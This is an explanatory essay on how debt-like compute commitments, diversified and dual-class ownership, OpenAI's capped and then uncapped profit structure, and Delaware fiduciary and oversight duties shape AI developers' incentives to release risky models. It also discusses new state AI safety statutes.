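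Data center owners do much of the borrowing on Anthropic's behalf. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that by the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun, and that the owners can borrow because Anthropic has promised to pay them. Their lenders depend on Anthropic's survival but have no contract with it about safety. Some may also be protected against losses. In June, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported $36 billion deal in which the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone would finance chips for Anthropic, with Broadcom supporting the value of the safer debt. Lenders who expect Broadcom to absorb a loss have less reason to ask how Anthropic tests its models.

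### How fixed commitments can encourage a gamble

Anthropic's commitments to buy and lease computing power resemble debt, because many of them oblige it to pay fixed sums whether or not customers want its models. These commitments had reached $900.9 billion by November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Anthropic's income is much less certain. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

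Such bills matter most when business goes badly. Suppose demand falls and the developer in the example is worth only $500 billion before it pays $480 billion of unavoidable bills, leaving its shares worth $20 billion. If a release would still earn $100 billion, shareholders would favor it at any probability of disaster below 83%, because nearly everything a disaster would destroy is owed to suppliers and landlords. Economists call this kind of risk-taking "gambling for resurrection". The $30 billion safeguard would be worth only $1.2 billion to shareholders, compared with $11 billion before demand fell.

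Anthropic was nowhere near this position in November. It had roughly $250 billion in cash, more than three times what it owed over the following year. Mowshowitz calculates that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Its shares were also worth far more than all its commitments combined.

The commitments are also less burdensome than a bank loan of the same size. The money buys computing power that Anthropic can use to earn revenue. The deals with SpaceX's AI business are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel them with 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027. The Google and Amazon minimums are harder to escape, since Anthropic can end those agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. Dario Amodei has said that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of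 what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is weak.

Still, the bills make a long delay harder to afford. Sharma suggests that boards estimate the cost of a 90-day delay. At $70.7 billion a year, about $17 billion would fall due in that time, compared with Anthropic's entire third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. Anthropic would keep earning from its existing models, so a single delay should be manageable, but it would be dangerous if customers were already leaving for a rival's better model. A missed payment could then quickly make matters worse. KSL reports that some defaults would make a large part of the lease payments due at once and restrict Anthropic's use of Broadcom's loans.

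### Owners of the whole market

An index fund buys shares in nearly every large listed company. A diversified owner of this kind gains when the developer prospers but loses when a disaster damages banks, airlines and shops. Suppose $5 trillion of the example's $20 trillion of harm falls on other listed companies, and nobody compensates them. For someone who owned the whole market, the expected result of the release would be

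$98 billion − $20 billion − $100 billion = −$22 billion

The first two terms are the developer's expected gain and loss. Together they leave its own shareholders an expected $78 billion better off. The third term is 2% of $5 trillion, or $100 billion. An owner of the whole market would favor the release only if the probability of disaster were below about 1.6%.

She would also pay for the $30 billion safeguard, which is worth $61 billion to her. With the safeguard in place, the release would bring her about $9 billion on average, so she would go ahead. But the remaining $15 trillion of harm falls on people and businesses outside her portfolio, and even a 1% chance of that harm would cost them $150 billion on average.

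Diversified owners also have less to gain from races between companies. If $80 billion of the developer's $100 billion gain came at the expense of a listed rival, the whole-market owner would lose about $100 billion on average instead of $22 billion. But she also shares in the benefits that AI brings to other companies. If a successful release instead added $100 billion to the value of the rest of the market, she would gain $76 billion on average and would want the release to go ahead.

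In *Externalities and the Common Owner* (2020), the legal scholar Madison Condon argues that big fund managers, which hold stakes in most listed companies, should press a company to give up some profit when earning it costs the rest of their portfolio more. Her main example is climate change, because one company's emissions can reduce the value of many others. Similarly, Chakravorti points out that Anthropic's prospectus does not discuss whether the costs its products impose on others might eventually reach its own shareholders.

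But fund managers have little to gain from acting on this. Suppose a manager holds 5% of the market for clients and charges them 0.05% of their assets a year. Stopping the release in the example would save those clients $1.1 billion but raise the manager's fees by only about $550,000 a year. A serious investigation of one model's dangers could easily cost more than that, and competing funds with the same shares would benefit without paying for it. The manager would also need to learn about the danger before the release, but most shareholder votes take place once a year.

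### McRitchie v. Zuckerberg

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, sued in Delaware, where Meta is incorporated, to establish a legal duty to protect the interests of diversified shareholders. He sued Meta's directors, two of its executives and Mark Zuckerberg as its controlling shareholder. According to his complaint, institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many of them were legally required to diversify. He claimed that Meta's leaders had raised its profits by keeping users engaged at the expense of their safety, and that this harmed the wider economy and thus shareholders' other investments. He also pointed out that Meta had cited $5 billion of safety spending when opposing shareholder proposals, but had spent $44 billion on share buybacks in 2021.

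McRitchie's theory would have exposed many decisions to lawsuits. Directors with much of their wealth in Meta would have had a conflict of interest with diversified shareholders, so they would have had to prove in court that their decisions were entirely fair. They could have avoided this by diversifying their holdings. McRitchie also proposed a narrower version that would apply the duty only to companies with an outsized effect on the economy, a group that might well include the leading AI developers.

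Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company, an assumption so basic to Delaware law that earlier courts had seen no need to state it. He said McRitchie had "rediscovered the concept of externalities", which the law can address through regulation or taxes. He also said a company's founders could still write a duty to diversified shareholders into its charter. At most AI developers, though, the people who could adopt such a charter have large stakes in the company itself.

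The ruling also does not clearly forbid a board from considering its shareholders' other investments. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) accepts that directors have no duty to consider them but argues that directors may. It criticizes some of the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on this.

### Who holds the votes

Even a determined index fund would lose a vote against the founders at several of the largest AI developers. Meta's founder, Zuckerberg, owned 13.6% of its shares by value when McRitchie sued, but he had a majority of the votes because his shares carry ten votes each. Alphabet, Google's parent, has shares with ten votes, one vote and none, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half the votes in 2025. Elon Musk held more than three-quarters of the votes at SpaceX, with less than half of its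 shares, in the years before it acquired his AI company xAI in February 2026. At Anthropic, a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1% of the general vote. According to a passage in the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes, public shareholders usually cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

Investors often accept such terms. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed since 1980. In that data, companies with more than one class beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points.

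A founder who controls the company can delay a dangerous model even if venture funds and option holders want it released, or release it even though index funds would lose from a disaster. The index funds cannot easily sell in protest, because they have promised their clients to hold whatever is in the index.

### Shareholder proposals and share prices

Shareholders of American companies can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting, though most are only requests. Support for shareholder proposals of all kinds averaged 27.9% in 2026, on fewer proposals than before (Randall, *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, 2026). A union federation's request that Apple report on its use of AI won about 37.5% of the vote in February 2024, one of the strongest results for a proposal on AI. In 2026, Walmart's investors rejected a proposal about AI's effect on workers (Reuters,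 *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026).

In June 2026, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which owns shares in thousands of companies, backed the effort. This is roughly what Condon would predict, although the request concerned the uses of existing products and would not have given shareholders a say over releases.

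Published vote shares can understate support among outside investors. If founders with 55% of the votes oppose a proposal and it receives 20% of the total, about 44% of the remaining votes favored it. But the proposal cannot pass without the founders, so the board can more easily ignore the result.

Other investors want to know whether AI is making them money. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, has filed proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle asking for reports on the returns from their AI spending, according to SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence*. In its Amazon proposal for 2027, SOC Investment Group (2026) complains that Amazon's free cash flow fell to minus $42 billion over twelve months. It says the shares dropped 7% after the company's third-quarter results because investment spending exceeded analysts' estimates by nearly $19 billion. Pressure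 to show a return on that spending could make a board less willing to hold back a model.

There is little evidence on whether unsafe behavior lowers AI developers' share prices, and Anthropic's shares have traded only since November. Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day in February 2023 after its chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. But the mistake harmed nobody, and investors were probably worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft and OpenAI. A drop in share price like that could encourage a company to release its next model sooner.

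## Capping what investors can earn

A capped return is a contractual limit on what an investor can earn, with any excess going to a nonprofit or the public. It gives a venture fund less reason to steer companies toward the largest possible payoff. Someone who invests $1 million under a cap of 100 times her investment (written 100x) can collect up to $100 million. If her share of the profits would have been $1 billion, the other $900 million goes to the nonprofit or the public.

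A tax also diverts profits from investors, but a government sets it for all companies, and it normally takes only part of each extra dollar. A dividend limit restricts what a company may pay its shareholders in a given year. The profits it keeps still belong to the shareholders and raise the price of their shares, so an investor who waits can collect the gains by selling.

### The Windfall Clause

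A company can also promise to give away part of an enormous profit. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI developers commit in advance to donating some of any profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The amount would depend on the company's profits as a share of world output:

| Slice of profits, as a share of world output | Portion the company donates |
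|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

World output is now more than $100 trillion a year, so a company would owe nothing on at least its first $100 billion of annual profit. In the proposal's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, and donates about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit.

The pledge is cheap to make early. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. They accept that taxation might be better overall, but a pledge needs only the company's agreement, and the money can go to people in any country. They also worry that companies would avoid paying through contractual loopholes or creative accounting.

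The clause's rates are set so that a company would always gain by earning more, partly to discourage such evasion. The clause would therefore spread the gains from AI more widely but do little to make extreme profits less attractive, whereas a hard cap leaves the investor nothing above the ceiling.

### OpenAI's 2019 terms

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 it estimated that it would need about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Donors had given it $137 million in cash, according to OpenAI (2024).

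OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2019) announced that first-round investors could earn up to 100 times their investment and that the nonprofit would own everything above that. Employees' returns were also capped. Later investors would negotiate their own caps, which OpenAI expected to be lower as it made progress. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, was not part of the 100x round. The first round raised a little over $100 million, so its investors could together earn more than $10 billion.

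OpenAI's investors received claims on future profits but no ownership rights, and the company could reinvest the profits instead of paying them out, according to the Economist article *Smart money*. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that the company would become a nonprofit again once it had paid investors and employees what it owed them.

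Some observers doubted from the start that such a high cap would matter. TechCrunch pointed out that a $10 million investment would have to return $1 billion before the cap applied. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later sued it, made a similar point in court when asked about his earlier testimony that capped profits were acceptable. He replied, "It depends on how high the cap is," and added that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026).

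### When a cap makes investors cautious

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saw the cap as a way to change behavior as well as share money. In *How Machine Intelligence Will Reshape Wealth And Power*, a 2021 interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he said OpenAI had been very nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit" and thought the cap avoided the worst of it.

Suppose a company can choose between a safe course that returns 5x for certain and a gamble with a 1% chance of 1,000x and a 99% chance of nothing. The gamble returns 10x on average, so investors without a cap prefer it. With a 100x cap, it returns 1x on average, so they prefer the safe course. With a 25% tax on gains instead of a cap, they would still prefer the gamble, which would return about 7.5x on average after tax, compared with 4x for the safe course.

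Now suppose the gamble is a 20% chance of 50x. It again returns 10x on average, but it never reaches the 100x ceiling, so the cap has no effect and investors still prefer the gamble to a sure 5x. A cap of 10x would make them choose the safe course, since the gamble would then return only 2x on average.

A cap limits how much investors can gain but doesn't increase how much they can lose. An investor whose company causes a pandemic loses only her stake, with or without a cap.

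A cap therefore makes investors more cautious the closer they are to it. In the worked example, shareholders of a $1 trillion developer stood to gain $100 billion from a release and would accept up to a 9.1% chance of disaster. If a cap let them keep only $10 billion of that gain, they would accept about 1%. Once they had reached the cap, they would accept no risk at all because, like lenders, they could lose money from the release but not gain any.

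A cap can also make investors accept more risk. Suppose $400 billion of the developer's $1 trillion value reflects the chance of very large profits in the distant future, all of them above the cap. The cap reduces the shareholders' stake to $600 billion. Because they have less to lose, they would now accept up to a 14.3% chance of disaster if the release would still earn them the full $100 billion.

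The nonprofit would receive any returns above the cap. In the 1,000x gamble, it would collect 900x if the gamble succeeded, or 9x on average, and nothing from the safe course. A nonprofit that wanted only to maximise its charitable budget would therefore choose the gamble. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company, so the cap could make the company safer only if the nonprofit's board cared about more than money.

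A cap doesn't remove the reason to hurry either. An investor would rather earn a 100x return in five years than in ten, and a company that falls behind its rivals may never deliver it. Altman told Klein that racing between developers was the incentive that still worried him most, and that companies would have to agree among themselves to stop it.

### From 100x to no cap

In the same interview, Altman said the cap had come down with every funding round and was in "single digits now". He was apparently describing the terms for new investors, according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, an online post that pieces together the changes. A cap that low could have affected many ordinary business decisions, whereas the original one mattered only if OpenAI became extraordinarily successful.

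OpenAI later loosened the terms. *Non-profit motives*, a 2023 article in The Economist, reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year starting in 2025. At that rate, a 100x cap would double in about four years and exceed 600x in ten. Investors who had reached the cap would again profit from growth, but they would have to wait for the cap to rise.

The cap disappeared on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalisation that exchanged all the old claims on its profits for ordinary stock, which has no ceiling on returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%. The foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board, and one of its committees can halt a release.

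The foundation also received a warrant, a right to acquire more shares later. It pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, which would take growth of about 16.6% a year. The further the price is above that threshold then, the more shares the foundation gets. But OpenAI has not said how many shares the warrant covers, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out, so outsiders cannot calculate what it would pay.

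At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity and rights to about $26.8 billion of shares, according to a tax filing covered in a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Those rights are presumably the warrant. The total has almost certainly grown since then, because investors have valued OpenAI more highly. Sales of new shares can reduce the foundation's percentage even while its stake becomes more valuable.

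The foundation's 26% stake gives it the same financial incentive as any other shareholder when the company considers a risky release, since it gains and loses in the same proportion. The warrant could make the foundation more willing to take risks because, like the manager's options described earlier, it pays nothing for modest success and rewards gambles that might push the share price past the threshold. The nonprofit's old claim on everything above the caps had a similar effect.

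### What the nonprofit gave up

Mowshowitz (2025) argues in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up more than $250 billion, and plausibly more than $500 billion. He quotes a promise by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that if the company succeeded, "all but a fraction is returned to the world".

The comparison depends on how much investors could have collected under the old caps. Mowshowitz cites the financial columnist Matt Levine's estimate of about $272 billion but considers it too low. Using Levine's figure, if OpenAI eventually pays out $1 trillion in total, the nonprofit would have received $728 billion under the caps but gets only $260 billion from its 26% stake. The nonprofit does better under the new terms only if the total is below about $368 billion.

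Removing the caps might help OpenAI raise more money and grow larger, so the foundation's smaller share could still be worth more. But the company would have to pay out $2.8 trillion instead of $1 trillion for the foundation to break even, which is a lot to expect from a change in financing terms.

The planned 20% annual increase helps OpenAI's case more. If it applied to every investor's cap, $272 billion would grow to about $1.7 trillion in ten years. Investors could then have taken the entire $1 trillion if OpenAI had waited that long to pay them. The nonprofit may therefore have lost much less than it would have under the original terms, but only because OpenAI had already weakened those terms.

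### Whether the cap had to go

OpenAI mainly argued that it needed more capital than it could raise under the cap. In December 2024 its board wrote that investors "need conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". By the following May, OpenAI (2025) said it needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually perhaps trillions, though it had once expected to need $10 billion. Altman also said that ordinary stock would make acquisitions easier, according to Fortune (2025).

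Investors whose returns are capped demand better terms on profits below the cap. Under a 10x cap, the venture fund described earlier, with a single 100x return among its 20 companies, would get back only half of its clients' $1 billion. A capped company has to offer such a fund a larger share of those profits or look for investors who think success is likely. Fortune (2024) reported that some potential investors may already have turned OpenAI down because of its structure and cap.

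OpenAI nevertheless raised $6.6 billion in 2024, then the largest venture capital round in history, while the caps were in force. The investors may not have expected the structure to last, which weakens the round as evidence for caps. Those in OpenAI's two most recent rounds could reportedly demand tens of billions of dollars back if the company did not end the nonprofit's control by certain dates, according to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*.

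Mowshowitz accepts that new investors might have insisted on uncapped shares, but says OpenAI could have offered them without lifting the caps on earlier investors. He also doubts that investors who bought in at a valuation below $200 billion would have asked for refunds when the company was worth $500 billion. The critics' best argument is that raising new money does not by itself require a gift to earlier investors. OpenAI may still have needed those investors' consent to simplify its structure, which would have given them bargaining power.

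Altman gave another reason in his May 2025 letter to employees, writing that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. Competition makes a cap harder to sustain, because investors can put their money into an uncapped rival. But it also makes extreme profits less likely, so a high cap should cost investors less. And if a cap is meant to reduce the incentive to race, the case for it is stronger when several companies are racing.

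In 2021 Altman told Klein that the plan for sharing returns above the threshold was settled: "The ink is dry on that." But a cap is a contract, and the parties can rewrite it. Investors have the most to gain from rewriting it when very large profits start to look likely, which is also when the cap would begin to affect their choices.

If investors expect this, the cap may not make them cautious even while it is in force. Investors with a 100x cap would still choose a 1% chance of a 1,000x return over a sure 5x if they thought the company was more than 44% likely to lift the cap before paying them. The public, which was supposed to receive the excess, had no vote on OpenAI's change. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated over the recapitalisation for nearly a year and obtained commitments on safety and control, but they let OpenAI remove the caps.

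## What the law asks of directors in an ordinary corporation

Once OpenAI removed its cap, investors could again gain from every extra dollar the company earned. Directors have no legal duty to approve every release likely to make money, although many people believe they do. Under Delaware corporate law, which most large American companies follow, a board can nearly always hold back a profitable model or release a dangerous one without breaching a duty to its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance other interests against profit, but most of the rules for ordinary companies apply to them too.

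### Care, loyalty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and think before they decide, so a director who approves a launch without asking for the test results may breach it. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. A director breaches it if she approves the launch because she secretly owns part of a big customer.

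Courts rarely hold directors liable for bad decisions. Under the business judgment rule, judges do not second-guess directors who are informed, act in good faith and have no conflict of interest. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, wrote that a decision might look "stupid" or even "egregious" to a judge or jury without making anyone liable, so long as the directors used a rational process or were honestly trying to advance the company's interests. William Allen, who then headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, thought that second-guessing would hurt investors in the long run. He also thought that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors, but the people threatened by a dangerous model had no vote in those elections.

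Delaware also lets a company's charter free directors from paying damages for carelessness, even gross negligence. This protection, called exculpation, cannot cover disloyalty, bad faith or a knowing violation of the law. Executives get less protection, because the charter cannot shield them from damages for gross negligence when shareholders sue on the company's behalf. That could matter at Anthropic, where the chief executive has a large part in the final decision on a release.

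Shareholders usually enforce directors' duties through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf. Any money recovered goes to the company, so damages depend on what the company lost. A family that lost someone in the disaster has to bring a separate claim.

### Whether directors must approve a profitable release

Someone who thinks a board must approve a profitable release assumes that directors must pursue shareholders' financial interests, that a release with a positive expected profit serves those interests, and that a court will hold directors liable for refusing it.

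Delaware judges largely accept that directors must pursue shareholders' financial interests, a principle called shareholder primacy. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010) concerned the classified-advertising site Craigslist. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the company and charged for few of its ads. eBay owned 28.4% and had launched a competing site. Newmark and Buckmaster adopted a "rights plan", which dilutes an outsider who buys too many shares, and defended it as protecting Craigslist's culture of public service. Chandler held that directors of a for-profit company cannot defend such a measure by saying they do not want to run the company for its shareholders' financial benefit.

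He cancelled the rights plan and an issue of new shares but let the board stagger its elections, which kept eBay from choosing a director on its own, according to Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. He did not order Craigslist to charge for more ads. The ruling went against directors who had openly rejected shareholder value and used their power against another shareholder. A board that delayed a model would be in a similar position only if it recorded that the release was good for shareholders in every respect and that it was delaying purely for the sake of outsiders. Directors who feared lawsuits, new regulation, the loss of customers or a disaster that might destroy the company would have a conventional business reason to delay.

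Showing that a particular release serves shareholders is harder. In the worked example, they gain on average if the probability of disaster is 2%, but lose an average of $10 billion if it is 10%. No judge could say with confidence which probability was right. The board could also delay the release rather than cancel it. If a delay would cut the risk from 2% to 1% and cost less than about $11 billion of the model's earnings, shareholders would do better to wait.

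The claim about liability is the weakest of the three. Even if the release were plainly worth more to shareholders, refusing it would be a business judgment, and a shareholder who sued would need evidence of bad faith, a conflict of interest or gross inattention to have a chance of winning. Directors have more reason to fear being voted out than being sued. At a company whose founder holds most of the votes, they mainly have to satisfy the founder.

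The same rule protects a board that goes ahead. Directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so harm to outsiders is not by itself a breach, even if a release does society far more harm than the company earns from it. The judge who dismissed the diversified shareholder's suit against Meta's leaders left such harms to regulation and taxes. Strine (2011) said much the same about a coal company in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*. Mine safety laws exist to protect miners, not shareholders, and lawmakers pass them because companies pursuing profit will otherwise shift harm onto other people.

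### The oversight duty

Directors can also breach a duty by failing to find out what their company is doing. In the Caremark case, a healthcare company had paid doctors who sent it patients. Federal law forbids payments meant to attract patients on government health programs. Caremark pleaded guilty to mail fraud and had to pay about $250 million in all. Its shareholders argued that the directors should have known.

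Allen held that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has an adequate system for bringing such problems to their attention. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" to do so would make them liable. He found almost no evidence of such a failure at Caremark, where lawyers regularly reviewed the rules on contracts with doctors, an ethics committee met and outside auditors had found no serious weakness. He wrote that the shareholders' claim rested on "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win with. He approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing and the company promised a new compliance committee and more reports to the board.

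Ten years later, Delaware's Supreme Court adopted Allen's test in *Stone v. Ritter* (Holland, 2006). Employees of the bank AmSouth had failed to report suspicious transactions connected to a fraud on more than 40 investors, and the bank paid $50 million in fines and penalties. The board had set up a compliance program, and the shareholders who sued conceded that no warning signs had reached the directors, so the court upheld the dismissal of their suit.

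But the court also held that directors breach their duty of loyalty if they knowingly fail to set up any reporting system, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. An exculpation clause protects directors from liability for carelessness but not disloyalty, so a director who loses such a case can owe damages personally.

Massey Energy had clear warnings before an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010. A fire killed two of its miners in 2006, and the company later pleaded guilty to willfully breaking safety rules. In 2009, inspectors ordered work at Upper Big Branch to stop 48 times, almost 19 times the national rate for such orders. Massey had also settled an earlier shareholder suit in 2008 by creating a board committee to report on safety every quarter. Settlements in these cases often require such a committee, but Massey's did not prevent the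 disaster.

Leo Strine, then a judge on the Court of Chancery, thought the shareholders' claim was strong enough to survive a motion to dismiss, but he was less sure that they could win at trial. He noted that outside directors have a weaker motive than managers to put profit ahead of the law, and doubted that even rich directors could pay damages that were large compared with the company's value. He also saw some tension in the idea that the chief executive, Don Blankenship, had knowingly risked destroying a mine that produced his profits. A similar argument holds that a valuable AI developer has too much to lose to be reckless. Whatever Blankenship intended, official investigations blamed the explosion on willful safety violations.

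No court decided whether Massey's directors had breached their duty. A competitor, Alpha, bought the company in 2011 and acquired its legal claims. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *In re Massey Energy Co. Derivative & Class Action Litigation* (2017) because the former shareholders no longer had the right to bring it, although the claim would otherwise have been viable. Criminal courts did convict several executives, including Blankenship.

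Massey's shareholders did surprisingly well after the disaster. The share price fell from $53.05 to $43.61 within weeks, but Alpha later offered 27% more than the price just before the explosion. The explosion may still have cost shareholders money, because competitors were already buying one another and might have paid more for an undamaged company. The shareholders' own expert estimated that Massey lost between $900 million and $1.4 billion.

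The ice cream maker Blue Bell had no board committee on food safety. In 2015 its products caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. Strine (2019), by then Delaware's chief justice, writes in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that managers received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014, but the minutes of that year's board meetings mention none of them. The board also had no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule about which reports managers had to pass on.

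The directors answered that Blue Bell followed federal food rules and that inspectors visited its plants. Strine replied that this showed only what managers were doing. Food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sold little besides ice cream, so the board itself had to try to monitor it. The Supreme Court reversed a lower court's dismissal of the suit, and the parties later settled for $60 million.

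Boeing's directors lost a similar argument after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly, and cared too much about producing planes quickly. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let the main claim proceed. JD Supra reports that Boeing's board then agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, which insurers paid. Grounding the aircraft cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered about 1% of the company's own loss.

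A board can satisfy the oversight duty even if its oversight is poor. Strine's opinion on Blue Bell cites a 2015 decision that dismissed a claim against General Motors' directors even though defects had killed customers. GM had a system for reporting risks to the board, and the shareholders argued that it should have had a better one. An AI developer whose board has a safety committee and regularly reads its reports would probably be safe from a claim like the one against Blue Bell.

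Lawyers therefore advise boards to keep good records. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) recommends that directors document their work on safety in a form they can give to shareholders who ask for the company's records. Some of this may produce only paperwork, but a director who has read a report of a dangerous test result can't later say that nobody told her, and consciously ignoring it is itself a breach of duty.

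### What a safety statute adds

Directors may not break the law on purpose, even if doing so would make the company money. Strine wrote in the Massey case that directors of Delaware companies have "no room to flout the law". They can lobby to change a rule they dislike, but must try in good faith to obey it in the meantime. In *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court listed intent to violate the law as an example of bad faith. Neither the business judgment rule nor an exculpation clause protects directors who make such a decision.

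A small fine can therefore matter more than its size suggests. Upper Big Branch's 515 citations and orders in 2009 brought penalties of $897,325, or about $1,700 each. Massey was worth roughly $3.5 billion, so the fines alone gave its shareholders little reason to want a safer mine. But such violations also made the claim against the directors credible. If Massey had had no safety rules to break, the shareholders would have had to argue that the directors had taken too much business risk, and they would very likely have lost.

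Frontier AI developers now have a few such rules to follow. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents (normally within 15 days), and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. It will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

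The penalties are tiny compared with what these companies are worth. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can fine one up to $1 million for a first violation. For Anthropic at $1.75 trillion, a $1 million fine is like 57 cents to someone with $1 million. If a fine were the only cost of breaking the rules, shareholders would pay it for a release that earned $100 billion. Directors who knowingly broke the law for that profit would breach their duty of loyalty.

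The reporting rules also make it harder for a board to remain ignorant. A developer that has to report an incident within 72 hours needs a way to learn of incidents quickly, and the board needs to know that it works. From 2028, an audit in Illinois might find that a company was not following its own framework. Directors who read the audit and did nothing would be in much the same position as Massey's directors, because they would have been warned in writing and would have no good explanation for failing to act.

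SB 53 still leaves a board much freedom. It sets no maximum level of risk, and the company writes its own framework, where vague promises are harder to break. Directors who reasonably rely on a lawyer's reading of an unclear rule are not knowingly breaking it, and Caremark's directors benefited from such advice.

The oversight duty applies less to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence than to binding law, because the accord's commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. A company does not break the law just by missing a deadline, but it might if it told investors that it had met the deadline. The auditors' reports could still give directors warnings that they cannot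 safely ignore.

### Delaware's 2025 changes and the moves to Texas

A 2025 Delaware law, SB 21, made some suits against directors and controlling shareholders harder to win. It protects most deals between a company and its controlling shareholder if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve them. Potter Anderson, the law firm that defended SB 21 for the state, says lawmakers passed it amid concern that companies might leave Delaware and stop paying fees there.

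In February 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court upheld SB 21 against a challenge by Thomas Rutledge, a Clearway Energy shareholder who had sued over a $117 million purchase from the company's controlling shareholder. A deal that meets the law's conditions is safe from both damages and court orders to undo it, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* adds that the law also covers past deals, except those already in court by 17 February 2025. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) groups the ruling with other recent decisions that protect Delaware's reputation as a good home for business.

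The rules on deals could protect, for example, a computing contract between an AI developer and another company its founder controls, but they do not change the oversight duty. SB 21's limits on shareholders' access to company records matter more for model releases, because shareholders need those records to show what a board knew. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Supreme Court* (2026) describes the limits as a way to curb "vexatious" demands.

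Shareholders can still normally get board minutes and the papers that directors received, but emails are now much harder to get. The Blue Bell suit relied on what the minutes left out, so a similar suit should still be possible. It would be harder to bring a case that depended on a safety researcher's private message to a director. The change also gives a board more control over the evidence, since it approves its own minutes.

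SpaceX and Tesla moved their legal homes from Delaware to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla. Texas law therefore governs SpaceX, the parent of xAI.

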